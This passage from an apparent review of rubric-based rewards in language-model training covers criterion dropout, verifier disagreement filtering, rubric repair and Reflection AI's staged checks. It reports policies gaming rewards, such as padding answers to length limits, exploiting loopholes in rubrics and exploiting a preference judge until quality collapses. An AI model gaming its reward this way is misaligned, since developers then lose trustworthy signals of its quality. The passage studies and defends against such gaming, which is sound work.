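| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine: best, late | Science: best, late |
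|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2%, 28.2% | 67.5%, 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9%, 29.2% | 69.4%, 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5%, 30.1% | 69.8%, 57.4% |

Across three policy sizes, dropout raised scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropout adds almost no overhead, but it only slows the decline. The science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better policy than running either dropout version to the end. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell exactly when to stop training.

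Some rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, so dropping one version leaves the other in place. A variant that drops similar criteria together improved the scores further.

### Discarding disputed answers

Another approach is to use two verifiers and ignore the answers on which they strongly disagree. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) gives such an answer the average reward of the remaining answers to the same prompt, so the answer has no effect on training.

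The best version scored 0.364 on HealthBench, compared with 0.339 for the best single verifier. On GPQA-Diamond the gain was much smaller, from 0.406 to 0.412. Simply averaging two verifiers' ratings didn't help. For one pair, averaging gave 0.307, between the results for the two verifiers used alone (0.296 and 0.338). Discarding the roughly 5% of answers on which that pair's ratings differed most raised the score to 0.347. The best version also gave more weight to the more certain rating.

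That version used GPT-4o-mini as one of its two verifiers, and GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the result may overstate its performance. The method also can't catch a mistake that both verifiers make, or one that the rubric doesn't cover.

The choice of verifier strongly affected padding. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, 97% of answers reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with about 4% before training. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same model as their strong verifier, so a verifier can apparently check criteria well and still encourage very long answers. Adding a length penalty to a run with GPT-4o-mini more than halved the average length without lowering the score, but the earlier experiments with length penalties show that developers should also check accuracy and confidence.

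### Repairing the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for loopholes in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. A language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and a second model confirms that the answer is seriously flawed. A third model then revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

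In one example, the rubric checked only whether the answer named the capital of France, so an answer that named Paris but put it in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checked the continent.

Across nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, 3.12 percentage points more than the best competing method and 7 points more than rubrics written in one attempt. The average number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain doesn't come from longer lists. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible flaws instead of writing an actual bad answer.

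The team then trained three small policies on 2,000 chatbot prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that corrected for length or style. These are good signs, but AI judges scored the policies, and the benchmark scores don't show whether quality would have fallen with longer training. If the model that confirms flaws makes a mistake, that mistake can also end up in the rubric.

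*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares real attempts at a task instead of inventing bad ones. If two spreadsheets differ in an important way but get the same score, the rubric is probably missing a criterion. The team's rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for rubrics written from the task alone. The team tested these rubrics for grading, not for training. When they audited 19 repaired rubrics, they also judged the benchmark's reference solution to be wrong in 11 cases, so a developer should not assume that a reference answer is correct.

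### Staged checks in a large training run

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company combined several of these ideas to train a 501-billion-parameter model on professional work, such as reports and spreadsheets.

1. Automated checks look for missing, overlapping or badly weighted criteria.
2. AI attackers try to earn credit without doing the task properly. Some can see the rubric and others can't.
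3. One judge grades the finished work against the rubric, while another decides whether it achieves the professional goal. A disagreement suggests that the task is exploitable.
4. Trial runs check that the task is solvable and that training on it works as intended.
5. During training, an "integrity judge" gives zero reward to any attempt it catches using a shortcut. Later audits look for new tricks, and the team removes exploitable tasks until it has repaired them.

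The third step makes much the same comparison that exposed the flawed rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, but before training. It works only if the second judge notices problems that the rubric misses.

Reflection AI also turned the rubric score into a pass or fail, using a threshold chosen by experiment. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, the padded painkiller answer would pass and the short one would fail. For some instruction-following tasks, an answer had to meet every required criterion to pass, which neither painkiller answer does. The company says this all-or-nothing rule was better than partial credit at training the model to complete whole tasks.

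For open-ended conversation, Reflection AI used a learned preference judge and checked it against human ratings. Every two weeks, five people rated each pair of answers from the latest versions of the model and its competitors. In the first version of this training, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge, but in the final version quality improved throughout. The company's automated test predicted that its model would beat a competitor, GLM-5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred the company's model in 56.3%.

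This is encouraging because it is a check against people rather than another language model. But it concerns the conversation training, so it isn't evidence that the staged rubric checks worked. The company also changed many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much any single check contributed.

### What experts could do besides writing rubrics

A developer could test whether expert rubrics are safer by training separate copies of the same policy, at equal cost, against physicians' rubrics, machine-written rubrics and a reward model fitted to physicians' comparisons. Other physicians would then compare answers from several stages of each run, without seeing a rubric or knowing which policy wrote each answer. The developer would need to measure how far quality falls after its peak, as well as how high the peak is.

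Until someone runs that test, experts' time is probably better spent correcting rubrics than writing every criterion from scratch. A language model with a good reference answer can already produce a useful list of things an answer should include. Experts can read the answers that score highest during training, look for errors the rubric didn't penalize, and add or reweight criteria to address them. They should also judge some answers without the rubric, because an expert who only ticks off criteria may miss the same problems as the verifier.

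A separate fact-check may catch false claims better than a longer list of possible mistakes. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained research agents on machine-written rubrics but added a fact-checking reward. In the painkiller example, such a check could penalise the claim about alcohol even if the rubric did not mention it.
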